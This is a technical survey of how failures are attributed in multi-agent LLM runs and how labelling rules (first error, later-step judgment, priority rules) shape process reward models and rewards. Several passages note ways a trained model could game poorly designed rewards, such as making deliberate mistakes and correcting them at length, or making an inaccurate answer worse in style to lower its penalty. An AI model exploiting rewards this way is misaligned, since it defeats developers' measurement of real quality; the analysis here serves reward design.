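*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the paper chooses the earliest. Step 2 qualifies because the planner would never have called the file agent if the browser agent had read the report.

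Barke and colleagues use the test of recovery. The planner recovered from step 2 by trying another agent, but nobody corrected step 4.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. This is a stricter version of the recovery test. If another agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run can still succeed until that agent misses it, so the checker's approval at step 5 is decisive.

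Each of these definitions is hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues assume that once a mistake is corrected, the later steps change "to ensure correctness". If this means that the agents make no further mistakes, correcting the first mistake in a run always leads to success, so the first mistake is always the decisive one. If it means only that the agents react to the correction, the annotator has to guess what they would have done. Inevitability is also hard to judge because a language model could in principle notice a mistake at any point before the final answer, so in practice annotators have to decide whose job it was to notice it.

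In some runs, as in the Suez answer, no single correction would reverse the failure. For these runs, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most.

In one example, agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, the browser agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The planner passed these on unchecked at step 9, and at step 12 another agent made up a solution based on them. Correcting step 8 or 9 would have improved the answer but not fully fixed it, so the attribution lists only step 12.

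The DCFA method estimates the effect of a correction by correcting the log up to a given step and leaving the later text unchanged. This probably favours late mistakes, because correcting step 8 can't improve the answer much while the made-up solution from step 12 is still in the log.

### Two expert teams and the same 44 runs

Zhang and colleagues used their definition to build Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system with five specialised agents.

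Three experts labelled the runs in three rounds. They first divided the runs among themselves, named one agent and one step for each, and noted whether they were certain. Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed these until they all agreed. Finally, each expert checked another's labels. The work took 84 hours in total.

Because the experts settled their disagreements through discussion, the final labels don't show which runs had a second reasonable answer. The experts also may not have strictly followed the definition, which specifies the earliest decisive mistake. Zhang and colleagues also describe them as selecting the most severe mistakes, and acknowledge that severity can be subjective.

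Barke and colleagues relabelled 44 of the Magentic-One runs for AGENTRX. They chose the same step as Who&When in only 16 (36%). Their annotators agreed closely with each other (a mean kappa of 0.89), so much of the disagreement with Who&When probably comes from the different definitions.

In one of these runs, the agents needed information from online documents. Who&When names step 3, where the browser agent couldn't access them. AGENTRX names step 33, where a file agent had downloaded a paper and then tried to open it at a location that didn't exist. Barke and colleagues argue that the early failure wasn't the cause because the planner recovered from it by switching to the file agent. But if the browser agent had succeeded, the planner wouldn't have needed the file agent, so step 3 can still be correct under Who&When's definition. A developer would work on the browser agent if they used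 Who&When's label and on the file agent if they used AGENTRX's.

AGENTRX keeps the annotators' full list of failures, including those from which the agents recovered. As with a death certificate, someone who prefers another definition of the decisive error can apply it to the list later. The annotators described each failure and developed nine categories from their descriptions, such as "invalid invocation" for a badly formed tool call and "misinterpretation of tool output".

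The 44 Magentic-One runs contain 295 failures, an average of 6.7 each, but some of them share a cause. In one run with 22 failures, nine are the browser agent failing to find information for the right date, and several more are the planner's repeated attempts to get the answer by email. The failure count therefore depends partly on how long an agent repeats a mistake before it gives up or tries something else.

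### Naming the critical category or any category

Barke and colleagues also built a system to help an LLM judge diagnose failed runs. The system derives rules from the tool descriptions, any written policies and the run so far. For example, if an agent reports how many T-shirts are available, a rule can require the number to match the tool's output. The system checks every step against the rules and gives the violations to the judge, which names one critical step and one category.

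On runs from a retail customer service test, this raised the judge's accuracy at finding the critical step from 32% to 54%. On the longer Magentic-One runs, accuracy stayed at 32%.

In the first version of the paper, which covered 115 runs, the researchers scored the judge's category in two main ways. The strict score required it to match the category of the critical failure, while the lenient score accepted the category of any failure in the run.

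| Type of run | Runs | Failures per run | Matches the critical failure | Matches any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 29 | 1.3 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Incident management | 42 | 1.2 | 60.3% | 65.8% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 6.7 | About 37% | 57.6% |

The two scores are close when runs have few failures but differ by about 20 points on the Magentic-One runs. In those runs, about a third of the answers that the strict score counted as wrong named a category of failure that did occur. As with ImageNet's multiple labels, part of the gain is automatic because more answers count as correct. Even so, the judge would be more useful to a developer who wants to find any real problem than the strict score suggests.

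### What the log leaves out

Annotators may also name different steps because the log doesn't contain enough information. Who&When's logs show what each agent wrote but not the full instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of these runs, developers can't reliably identify the cause from the log.

Chen and colleagues' own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete inputs and the software needed to replay them. Three annotators divided the runs among themselves. In the first round of labelling, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step. Chen and colleagues don't report how many runs more than one person labelled independently, so it is unclear how much data these figures are based on. As with Who&When, the annotators then discussed doubtful cases and settled on a single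 answer for each run.

Giving complete logs to an LLM judge based on GPT-4o raised its accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent responsible for the failure, and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step. Each run still had only one correct answer.

Replaying the runs raised step accuracy further, to 33%. The judge suggested up to three mistakes, and the system replayed the run, steered the agent away from each mistake and checked the next three steps. Chen and colleagues didn't continue the replays to the end of the task because they had found that many failures came from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction might not save the run. If that is common, many runs have no single mistake whose correction would reverse the failure.

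### Letting experts mark every wrong step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) rejects the assumption that each run has one decisive step. For its dataset, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 runs and judged every step. When they marked a step as a failure, they explained why and described what the agent should have done. This took about 346 hours in total, or 24 minutes per run for each expert.

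Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts agreed somewhat more than these figures suggest. When one expert marked a step, a given colleague also marked it about 48% of the time on average.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to differences in perspective. For example, one expert may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code. But the guidelines also told experts to mark every repetition of a failure, and it is easy to miss one in a long log. The experts didn't check whether they would accept each other's marks, so some of the 56.1% could be oversights. Because the experts marked every wrong step, the figures don't measure how often they would have disagreed about the decisive one.

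MP-Bench ranks the steps in a run by how many experts marked them. A model reads the run three times and lists every mistake it finds, and a second ranking orders the steps by how often the model named them. MP-Bench compares the two rankings using normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). In the simplest version of nDCG, each step the model names earns one point per expert who marked it, divided by log₂(rank + 1), so steps the model ranks near the top count more. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score from 0 to 1.

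Suppose that in the revenue example, all three experts marked step 4, two marked step 5 and one marked step 2. The best possible total is 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76. A model that ranks step 5 first and step 4 second, and misses step 2, gets 2/1 + 3/1.58 = 3.89, so its score is 3.89/4.76 = 0.82. If step 4 were the only correct answer and the model had to name one step, it would name step 5 and get zero.

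### Did the single answer cause the poor results?

Early results on Who&When were bad. When GPT-4o read a whole log at once and knew the correct answer to the task, it named the right agent in 54% of the runs with algorithm-built teams, but the right step in only 12.5%. Picking a step at random would have been right 19% of the time. On MP-Bench, by contrast, all six models scored well above chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from Magentic-One, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on runs from algorithm-built teams, where they scored 0.31. (These scores use a version of nDCG that gives extra weight to steps marked by several experts.)

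In and colleagues conclude that the earlier results were poor because of the single-answer assumption, not because the models lacked the ability. Their experiment can't show this, because they changed several things at once. They used different models and runs, asked for every mistake instead of one, combined three readings and gave partial credit. To isolate the assumption's effect, they would have needed to score the same models on the same runs with and without it.

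Their results also give little support to the idea that repeated readings capture different perspectives. When the researchers turned off the randomness that makes a model's readings differ, GPT-4.1's score fell only from 0.535 to 0.516, and GPT-5.1's stayed at 0.552. Most of the score must therefore come from a single reading.

Better methods have since improved results on Who&When without changing its labels. Wang and colleagues first have a model map how the steps in a run depend on each other, then examine the steps around the suspected mistake more closely. On runs from algorithm-built teams, this raised GPT-5's step accuracy from 16%, when it read the whole log at once, to 48%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 53%. The GPT-5 comparison used the same model, runs and correct answers, so the single-answer format can't explain most of the original weakness there.

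The single-answer format limits how high a score can go. On the 44 runs that both teams labelled, a judge that reproduced every AGENTRX step would score 36% against Who&When. The best step accuracy on all of Who&When's Magentic-One runs is 24%, from GPT-5 with the new method. Some of the steps counted as errors may be ones that another group of experts would have chosen, but nobody can count them without a list of acceptable answers for each run.

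### The case for naming one step

A single decisive step shows a developer where to intervene, unlike a list of 22 failures, many of them repeats. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the first error that mattered and assign it to the model, the software around it, the environment or the program that grades the result. Each source calls for a different response. A weakness in the model might call for more training, while a faulty grader means the benchmark needs repair.

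Counts of single labels can also be useful when the individual labels are unreliable. On Who&When's Magentic-One runs, the three methods Zhang and colleagues tested all attributed the most failures to the browser agent, as did the experts, even though the methods' step accuracy was below 9%. A developer who only needed to know which agent to work on first could have relied on any of the three methods, at least by Who&When's definition.

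The decisive step isn't always the best place to intervene. In the revenue example, a checker that actually compared the years would catch the file agent's mistake and similar mistakes by other agents. Adding that comparison could help more than improving the file agent, even if the developer considers step 4 decisive.

Naming a single step is also useful only if the judge names the right one, which gets harder as logs grow. Raj and colleagues collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens and found that judges tended to settle on a plausible cause before reading all the evidence. To counter this, they told the judge three times to challenge its answer and look at parts of the log it hadn't read. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608, while just asking it to reconsider raised it only to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, both approaches raised the score from 0.356 to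 0.569.

The method made results worse on short logs, where the judge had already read almost everything. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437 on the Who&When runs from algorithm-built teams and from 0.310 to 0.241 on the AGENTRX retail runs. Raj and colleagues think the repeated challenges led the judge to abandon correct answers. Some of its new answers may also have been reasonable alternatives, but a dataset that accepts only one step per run as correct counts both kinds of change as errors.

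How developers combine several answers also matters. On TRAIL, a dataset that records multiple errors per run, Raj and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over four readings by Opus 4.8 lowered its score from 0.482 to 0.430. On MP-Bench, most models scored higher with ten combined readings than with three. The results may differ because a majority vote discards a mistake found in only one reading, whereas MP-Bench keeps it at a lower rank.

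### Training on the attributions

So far, researchers have mainly used these labels to train models that diagnose failures. Chen and colleagues cite two examples, AgenTracer and GraphTracer, in which small models trained for the task outperformed larger general ones. This training improves the diagnostic model but doesn't directly change the agents whose runs it examines.

Raj and colleagues suggest that attributions could also guide the training of agents, and note that some systems already learn from their failed runs. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues test an agent trained on decisive-error labels, so their results don't show whether such training helps or how much the choice of definition matters.

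Suppose a developer penalises the step that the annotator named in the revenue example. Depending on the definition, the penalty goes to the browser agent, the file agent or the checker. If training ignores the other steps, the other two agents learn nothing from this run. But assume-negative training treats their steps as examples of good work. If step 4 is labelled the decisive error, the browser agent would learn to stop at the web page and the checker would learn to approve figures without checking them.

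Errors by the judge add to the problem. If the judge had a step accuracy of 24%, the best result on Who&When's Magentic-One runs, about three-quarters of the penalties would go to steps the experts hadn't named. Some of those steps would contain real mistakes, but penalizing the others would discourage an agent from doing something correct.

A developer could avoid some of this damage by listing every failure, as AGENTRX does, even if only the critical one receives a penalty. The developer could then leave the other listed steps out of the good examples used in training. The list would have to be fairly complete, and MP-Bench suggests that one annotator isn't enough. Each of its three experts marked, on average, only about half of the steps that at least one of them considered wrong.

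## Marking only the first error in a chain of reasoning

When a language model solves a maths problem step by step, annotators often mark only the first wrong step. Unlike the decisive error in an agent's run, this step may not have affected the outcome, because the model may have corrected it later. This makes the first error easier to define, but the labels leave out everything the model did afterwards.

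### Where the rule comes from

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. For about 95% of the resulting dataset, PRM800K, labelling ended at the first negative step.

The researchers wanted to compare step labels with a single verdict on the whole solution, and labeling steps after the first mistake would have given the step labels an even greater advantage. The rule also limited the labelers' work, since anyone deciding whether a solution is correct must look for its first mistake anyway.

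On recent school exams and maths competitions, the process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from 100 candidates for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on whole-solution verdicts. The two models had different training data, but step labels also produced better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of model were trained on the same solutions.

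*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason for marking only the first error. If a solution gets x = 2 when x should be 3, the next steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong number. Whether those steps are correct depends on whether the annotator judges the algebra or the result. For each of the benchmark's 3,400 solutions, models must therefore find only the earliest error or confirm that there is none. A model's F1 score combines its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on those without.

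Even the first error can be hard to agree on. Three experts labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers added one or two more until three agreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Among the remaining solutions to the hardest problems, the first three experts all agreed on 80% of the flawless solutions but only 48% of the faulty ones.

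Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and marks the first step that isn't justified. ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it makes the solution invalid. A true but unjustified step can therefore be the first error under *LeanPRM*'s labels without counting as an error in ProcessBench. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its model's shortfall on ProcessBench, but doesn't test this.

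Zheng and colleagues didn't ask for the type of error because they considered errors too hard to categorise. Some reward models do learn error types for each step, including PathFinder-PRM, which the next section covers.

### One solution under three rules

Suppose a model has to find the area of a rectangular garden that is twice as long as it is wide and has a perimeter of 30 metres. It leaves out two of the sides at step 2 and points out the omission at step 4.

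| Step | Solution | Stop at the first error | Mark everything after it wrong | Judge each later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The width is w and the length is 2w | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | The perimeter is w + 2w = 30, so w = 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | The length is 20, so the area is 200 | No label | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | That left out two sides: 6w = 30, so w = 5 | No label | Wrong | Correct |
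| 5 | The length is 10 | No label | Wrong | Correct |
| 6 | The area is 5 × 10 = 50 | No label | Wrong | Correct |

Labelling a chain only up to its first error creates no false labels, provided that the developer leaves the four unlabelled steps out of training. Assume-negative training, which treats unlabelled steps as free of errors, would wrongly teach the reward model that step 3 is correct.

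The opposite rule is to mark every step after the first error as wrong. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes using this rule to train its baseline process reward models. The rule does little harm if a model never rechecks its earlier steps, because most steps after a mistake will then be wrong too. In the garden solution, it marks three correct steps as wrong, including the one that corrects the mistake.

Under some definitions, a wrong step counts as correct if the model later corrects the mistake. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. Step 2 of the garden solution would then count as correct, because the solution ends with the right answer. A common automatic method has a similar problem. It has a model finish the solution several times from a given step, and accepts the step if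 any completion reaches the right answer. This method therefore accepts more wrong steps when the model is better at correcting mistakes.

Annotators who judge each later step must also decide how to label step 3, where the arithmetic is right but the width is wrong. The table lists step 3 as wrong because it relies on step 2, but an annotator who looked only at the arithmetic would call it correct.

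### Labelling what comes after the error

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules for these decisions. Under "error propagation", a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach that has no errors. The last column of the table shows the result of applying these rules to the garden solution.

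The researchers first tested three existing process reward models on solutions that all had the right final answer. The models classified 79% to 98% of the solutions as correct when every step was right, but only 27% to 88% when the solution contained a mistake that was later corrected. The three models were trained on different kinds of labels, so these figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the first-error rule.

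Yang and colleagues then had an LLM judge apply their rules to long solutions, which gave them 1.7 million training samples. When people checked the judgments of several models, they accepted 96.3% of those from OpenAI's o1 but only 66.8% of those from GPT-4o.

To test the value of the later labels, the researchers trained one reward model on all the steps and another on the same solutions up to the first error. The second model had fewer labels, so they also trained a third on first-error labels from additional solutions, to match the total number. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 solutions to every test problem:

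| Training labels | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, with extra solutions | 79.2% | 16.7% |
| All steps | 79.2% | 23.3% |

With equal numbers of labels, the results on MATH500 were the same. With 16 or 32 solutions to choose from, the first-error model was slightly ahead. The lead on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, is seven correct answers to five.

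Labelling every step therefore seems to help mainly by providing more labels per solution. This helps a team that has few suitable problems or finds long solutions expensive to generate. A team that can generate solutions cheaply but pays people for each label may do just as well by stopping at the first error and moving on to another solution.

How a developer combines the step scores can also cancel the benefit of better labels. Lightman and colleagues multiply all the step scores. If a reward model gave each correct step in the garden solution 0.95 and each wrong one 0.1, the product would be 0.95⁴ × 0.1² = 0.008. A solution with only the four correct steps would get 0.81. Yang and colleagues use the final step's score, which would be 0.95 for both solutions.

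### The case for finding only the first error

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. They avoid the ambiguity of later steps by labelling the whole solution so far, called a prefix, rather than the latest step. If a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too. In the garden example, the label "wrong" is false for step 4 alone but true for the first four steps together. Process reward modelling then amounts to detecting the first error, since the shortest prefix with an error ends at the first wrong step.

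Their method, LCA, learns to find that step using only labels for whether each solution's final answer was right. The model estimates the probability p that each prefix of a solution contains an error, and is trained so that a weighted average of these estimates predicts whether the final answer is wrong. Each weight is proportional to e^(p/α), so the prefixes with the highest p count most, and a smaller α increases their influence.

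For example, if the estimates for three prefixes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the weighted average is 0.54 when α is 1 and 0.87 when α is 0.2. The researchers also tried using just the highest estimate, but the model then made meaningful predictions only for the complete solution.

LCA averaged an F1 score of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the next-best method that used no human step labels. When choosing among several solutions to MATH500 problems, it averaged 55.2% accuracy, one percentage point more than the next-best method.

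These gains are small, and training on human labels still works much better. Zheng and colleagues trained the same base model on the human-labelled PRM800K dataset and reached an F1 score of 56.5. The missing positions may not be the main reason for the gap, though. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues replaced the step labels on each PRM800K solution with a single label for whether it contained an error. With the best α they tried, their method came close to a model trained on the step labels.

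The larger problem may be that a right final answer doesn't reliably mean the reasoning was flawless. Among solutions with right answers, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to school-level problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest problems. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this source of noise. In the garden solution, the right answer at step 6 would train the model to overlook the mistake at step 2.

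Their main analysis leaves out solutions that correct themselves, although they say that a simple conceptual change extends the method to them.

### Letting a solution recover

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, also score the solution so far, but ask whether it contains an *unresolved* error. A prefix can therefore become valid again. At each step, their model estimates a break probability, b, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability, r, that it fixes reasoning that had gone wrong. If v is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is:

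v(1 − b) + (1 − v)r

Suppose the garden solution has a 10% chance of being valid after step 3. If step 4 has a 5% chance of breaking a valid solution and a 90% chance of repairing an invalid one, the chance that the solution is valid rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 90.5%. If repair were impossible, it would fall to 9.5%.

PRM800K has few examples of later steps repairing mistakes because its annotators stopped labelling at the first error. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of it and added solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. A right answer after an apparent mistake is evidence that a later step repaired it, so the model can learn about repairs that nobody labelled.

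The researchers also trained a version in which the repair probability was always zero, which isolates the effect of allowing recovery:

| Use of the reward model | With repair | Without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among complete solutions | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| Guiding a search step by step | 72.2 | 68.9 |
| Finding the first error (ProcessBench) | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Training another model | 65.4 | 63.2 |

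The ProcessBench figures are F1 scores, and the others are percentages of correct answers. Repair helped with all four uses, and it helped search the most. The reward model with repair probably kept some partial solutions that had gone wrong and then recovered, which the version without repair would have ranked too low.

In the training experiment, a model rewarded only for correct final answers scored 63.0%, so process rewards without repair added almost nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an existing reward model trained on many more step labels, raised the score to 63.3%. More than half of the new method's lead over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM came from AIME, one of six tests. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still better at finding the first error, with an F1 score of 70.5.

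### When a later error inherits its category

Annotators who judge every step and record the type of each error have to choose a type for mistakes that began in an earlier step. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of labeling for models that answer questions about sound recordings. Its 3,872 answers contain 23,497 steps, of which 9,693 are wrong.

A later step counts as wrong if it uses an earlier mistake to advance the argument, and it gets the same error category as that mistake where possible. If a model reports a dog bark that isn't in the recording and later bases its answer on the bark, both steps are "existence errors". Calling the later step a reasoning error would be misleading, because the reasoning would have been fine if the bark had been in the recording.

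This makes each label more informative about the cause, but it changes what the totals measure. Suppose that in 50 answers, a model hears a dog that isn't there and relies on it in three later steps. In another 50, it hears everything correctly but draws the wrong conclusion in the last step. The two kinds of error are equally common, but the totals depend on how annotators label the steps that rely on the dog:

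| Label for the later steps | Existence errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| No separate label | 50 | 50 |
| Same category as the original error | 200 | 50 |
| Reasoning error | 50 | 200 |

When later steps inherit an error's category, the error counts once for every step it affects, so errors that start early can add more to the total. In AudioProcessBench, existence errors make up 32% of wrong steps and reasoning errors 9%. Existence errors are common in early steps and reasoning errors tend to come later, so the gap in how often each kind starts is probably smaller. Zhao and colleagues may still be right that many failures begin with audio perception, since the first error is usually at step 2 or 3.

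The scheme also allows only one category for each wrong step. If a step relies on several earlier errors of different kinds, annotators use a priority rule to choose the most basic one. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, likewise allows several wrong steps but gives each only one primary error type. Judging every step keeps an early error from hiding later ones, but one error can still hide another within the same step.

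A team could avoid the counting problem by recording the step where each error began. It could then count original errors to decide what to repair, and count affected steps to measure how far those errors spread.

Another instruction in AudioProcessBench could hide corrected mistakes. The AI annotators were told to count a false claim as an error only if the reasoning that leads to the final answer relies on it, or if the final answer repeats it. Under a strict reading, the garden solution would have no errors, because its final answer doesn't depend on the wrong width.

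### Matching the rule to the use

A program that searches through many partial solutions can save time by dropping each one at its first error. This works well if models rarely recover from errors. If 5% of faulty solutions end up correct and 40% of fresh attempts do, starting again is usually better, even though it takes more steps. If half of the faulty solutions recover, dropping them all would waste a lot of good work. The developer can estimate both rates by letting a sample of faulty solutions run to the end.

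First-error labels also suit the checking of finished proofs, where one invalid step is reason enough to send the proof back.

Labels that mark only the first error are a poor basis for teaching a model to correct itself. Suppose a solution gets a width wrong at step 2. If every later step counts as wrong, the model gets the same low reward at step 4 whether it fixes the width or keeps using the wrong one. If the labels stop at step 2, the reward model has no examples of corrections to learn from, so its score for step 4 is unreliable.

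Judging each step solves this but can create a new problem if the developer adds up the rewards. With one point per correct step and none for a wrong one, the garden solution earns four points, the same as a flawless four-step solution. A model could earn more by making deliberate mistakes and correcting them at length.

Using the lowest step score as the reward would prevent this, and Jia and colleagues cite research in which it greatly reduced such exploitation. But the garden solution would then get the score of its worst step, no matter how well the model corrected that step. Scoring the solution by whether any error remains unresolved at the end gives credit for the correction without adding reward for the mistake.

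## What a reward model learns from one label per output

A first-error rule leaves out the mistakes after the first one, while a priority rule leaves out those that rank below the recorded one, wherever they are in the output. A team that knows how often each error occurs, and how often errors occur together, can calculate which errors the labels will omit and what a reward model will learn from them.

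### How often the form records each error

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers have a factual error, 20% miss an instruction and 40% have bad style. The errors are independent, so having one doesn't change an answer's chance of having another. Annotators check for the errors in that order and record only the first one they find.

They record every factual error. They record a missed instruction only if the answer has no factual error, which is true of 70% of answers, so its recorded rate is 0.7 × 20% = 14%. They record bad style only if the answer has neither of the other errors, which gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 40% = 22.4%. In general, if p₁, p₂ and so on are the true rates in order of priority, the recorded rate of error k is:

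pₖ × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ₋₁)

Now suppose the developer halves the number of factual errors and changes nothing else:

| Error | True rate before | Recorded before | True rate after | Recorded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Missed instruction | 20% | 14% | 20% | 17% |
| Bad style | 40% | 22.4% | 40% | 27.2% |

Missed instructions and bad style seem to have become more common, although they occur as often as before. A developer who trusted the counts might conclude that the repair had damaged the chatbot's style, and undo the repair.

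If the errors are independent, the team can correct the recorded rates without relabelling by dividing each one by the share of answers that have no higher-ranked label. The corrected rate is 14% / 70% = 20% for missed instructions and 22.4% / 56% = 40% for bad style.

But errors often occur together. A chatbot that misunderstands a question may get the facts wrong and miss an instruction. The recorded rate of an error is then its true rate times the share of answers with that error that have no higher-ranked one. If half of the answers that miss an instruction also have a factual error, the form records 10% instead of 14%, and the correction gives 14.3% instead of 20%. Halving the factual errors, both in these answers and in the rest, would raise the recorded rate from 10% to 15%. If the two errors never occurred together, the form would record all 20% before and after that change.

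### From labels to rewards

A reward model scores individual answers, so what it learns about each one matters more than the overall rates. Assume-negative training treats every answer with a masked error as an example of an answer without that error. How these examples affect the model depends on how well it can detect the higher-ranked errors.

A reward model that can detect factual errors copies the priority rule more exactly than one that can't. Of the badly written answers that follow instructions, annotators give 70% the style label, because the other 30% also have a factual error, which takes priority. A model that can't detect factual errors would predict a 70% chance of the style label for every one of these answers, which is too low but the same for all of them. A model that can detect factual errors would predict 100% for the accurate answers and 0% for the inaccurate ones, even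 though all of them are badly written.

Suppose the developer turns the predictions into a reward by subtracting 3 points for a factual error and 2 points for each of the other errors. If the model predicts the recorded label perfectly, it gives these rewards:

| Errors in the answer | Reward if every error counts | Reward if only the recorded error counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad style | −2 | −2 |
| Missed instruction and bad style | −4 | −2 |
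| Factual error | −3 | −3 |
| Factual error and bad style | −5 | −3 |
| All three | −7 | −3 |

An answer with only a factual error should score −3, and one that misses an instruction and is badly written should score −4. A single label records only one of the second answer's two faults, which raises its score to −2 and ranks it above the first. Under the usual formula for preference comparisons, a one-point lead means a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the answer, so the recorded labels lower the first answer's predicted chance from 73% to 27%.

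With the error rates in the example, this reversal would affect only about 1.6% of randomly chosen pairs of answers. In another 8.6%, two answers that deserve different rewards would get the same one. These ties also mean that the chatbot gets no extra reward for fixing a masked error. If it improves the style of an answer but leaves the factual error, the reward should rise from −5 to −3, but the recorded reward is −3 both times.

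Fixing the recorded error can also earn too little reward. If the chatbot corrects the fact but leaves the bad style, it should gain 3 points, but it gains only 1 because the style error now gets the label. If the penalty for bad style were 4 points instead of 2, correcting the fact would even lower the recorded reward, from −3 to −4. Labelling the most heavily penalised error first prevents this drop but not the other problems.

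Freitag and colleagues had translators mark at most five errors per segment, which has a similar effect. A segment with eight major errors gets 25 penalty points, the same as a segment with five, so a translation system that corrected three of the eight would not improve its score.

The damage from masking may shrink as training continues. A reward model that can detect factual errors still penalises bad style in accurate answers, so once a chatbot stops making factual errors, it is rewarded for better style. Masking then only delays the improvement in style. It does more lasting harm when the top-ranked error is hard to eliminate, because many answers continue to contain that error and their other errors don't affect the reward.

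### One choice among categories or a yes or no for each

Many classifiers end in a softmax, which turns a score for each category into probabilities that add up to 100%. The probability of category i is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^s over all categories, so raising one category's score lowers the other categories' probabilities. This suits an output that can have only one label. A sigmoid converts each score separately, as 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so several errors can each have a probability near 100%.

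Changing from a softmax to a sigmoid doesn't recover labels that nobody recorded. The next table shows what each would ideally predict for an answer with a factual error and bad style, and the resulting average penalty.

| Training labels | Output | Factual error | Bad style | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors | Sigmoid | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Both errors | Softmax | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Only the higher-ranked error | Sigmoid | 100% | 0% | 3 |
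| Only the higher-ranked error | Softmax | 100% | 0% | 3 |

The second row assumes a common method of training a softmax on several labels, which *sigmoidF1* (2021) describes. The method turns each output into one training example per label, so half of the examples for this answer are labeled "factual error" and half "bad style". The resulting penalty is 2.5 points, which is lower than the 3 points for a factual error alone. A chatbot could therefore raise its reward by making an inaccurate answer badly written too. Collecting every label helps only if the reward model can also predict several labels for the same output.

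*A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification* (Wydmuch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2018) works out part of this theory for systems that tag items from very long lists of labels. If the data is complete, training a separate yes/no prediction for each label with the standard log loss leads to each label's true probability. Some popular tools instead picked one of an item's labels at random and trained a softmax on it.

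In the paper's example, an item has a 10% chance of having only label A, a 50% chance of having both A and B, and a 40% chance of having only C. The true probabilities are therefore 60% for A, 50% for B and 40% for C. When one label is picked at random from each item, they become 35%, 25% and 40%. C, the least likely label, now ranks first because it never appears with another label.

Wydmuch and colleagues prove that picking one of an output's labels at random keeps the labels in the right order if the labels are independent. A priority rule does not guarantee this. In the chatbot example, bad style is the most common error, but factual errors get the most labels under that rule. Picking at random would record bad style in 30.8% of the same answers, factual errors in 21.8% and missed instructions in 13.8%. These rates are all too low, but they are in the right order.

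### A reward system built on a priority rule

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used a priority rule to train a real system. They wanted to replace the single score of a preference-based reward model with separate scores for different errors. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), trained T5-large, a small language model, to write long answers to questions using passages from Wikipedia. Annotators looked for three types of error:

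| Error type | Definition | Unit that the reward model scores | Agreement between two annotators | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 83% | 0.3 |
| Factuality | Facts that contradict the passages or don't appear in them | Sentence | 92% | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Missing information that the passages contain | Whole answer | 85% | 0.3 |

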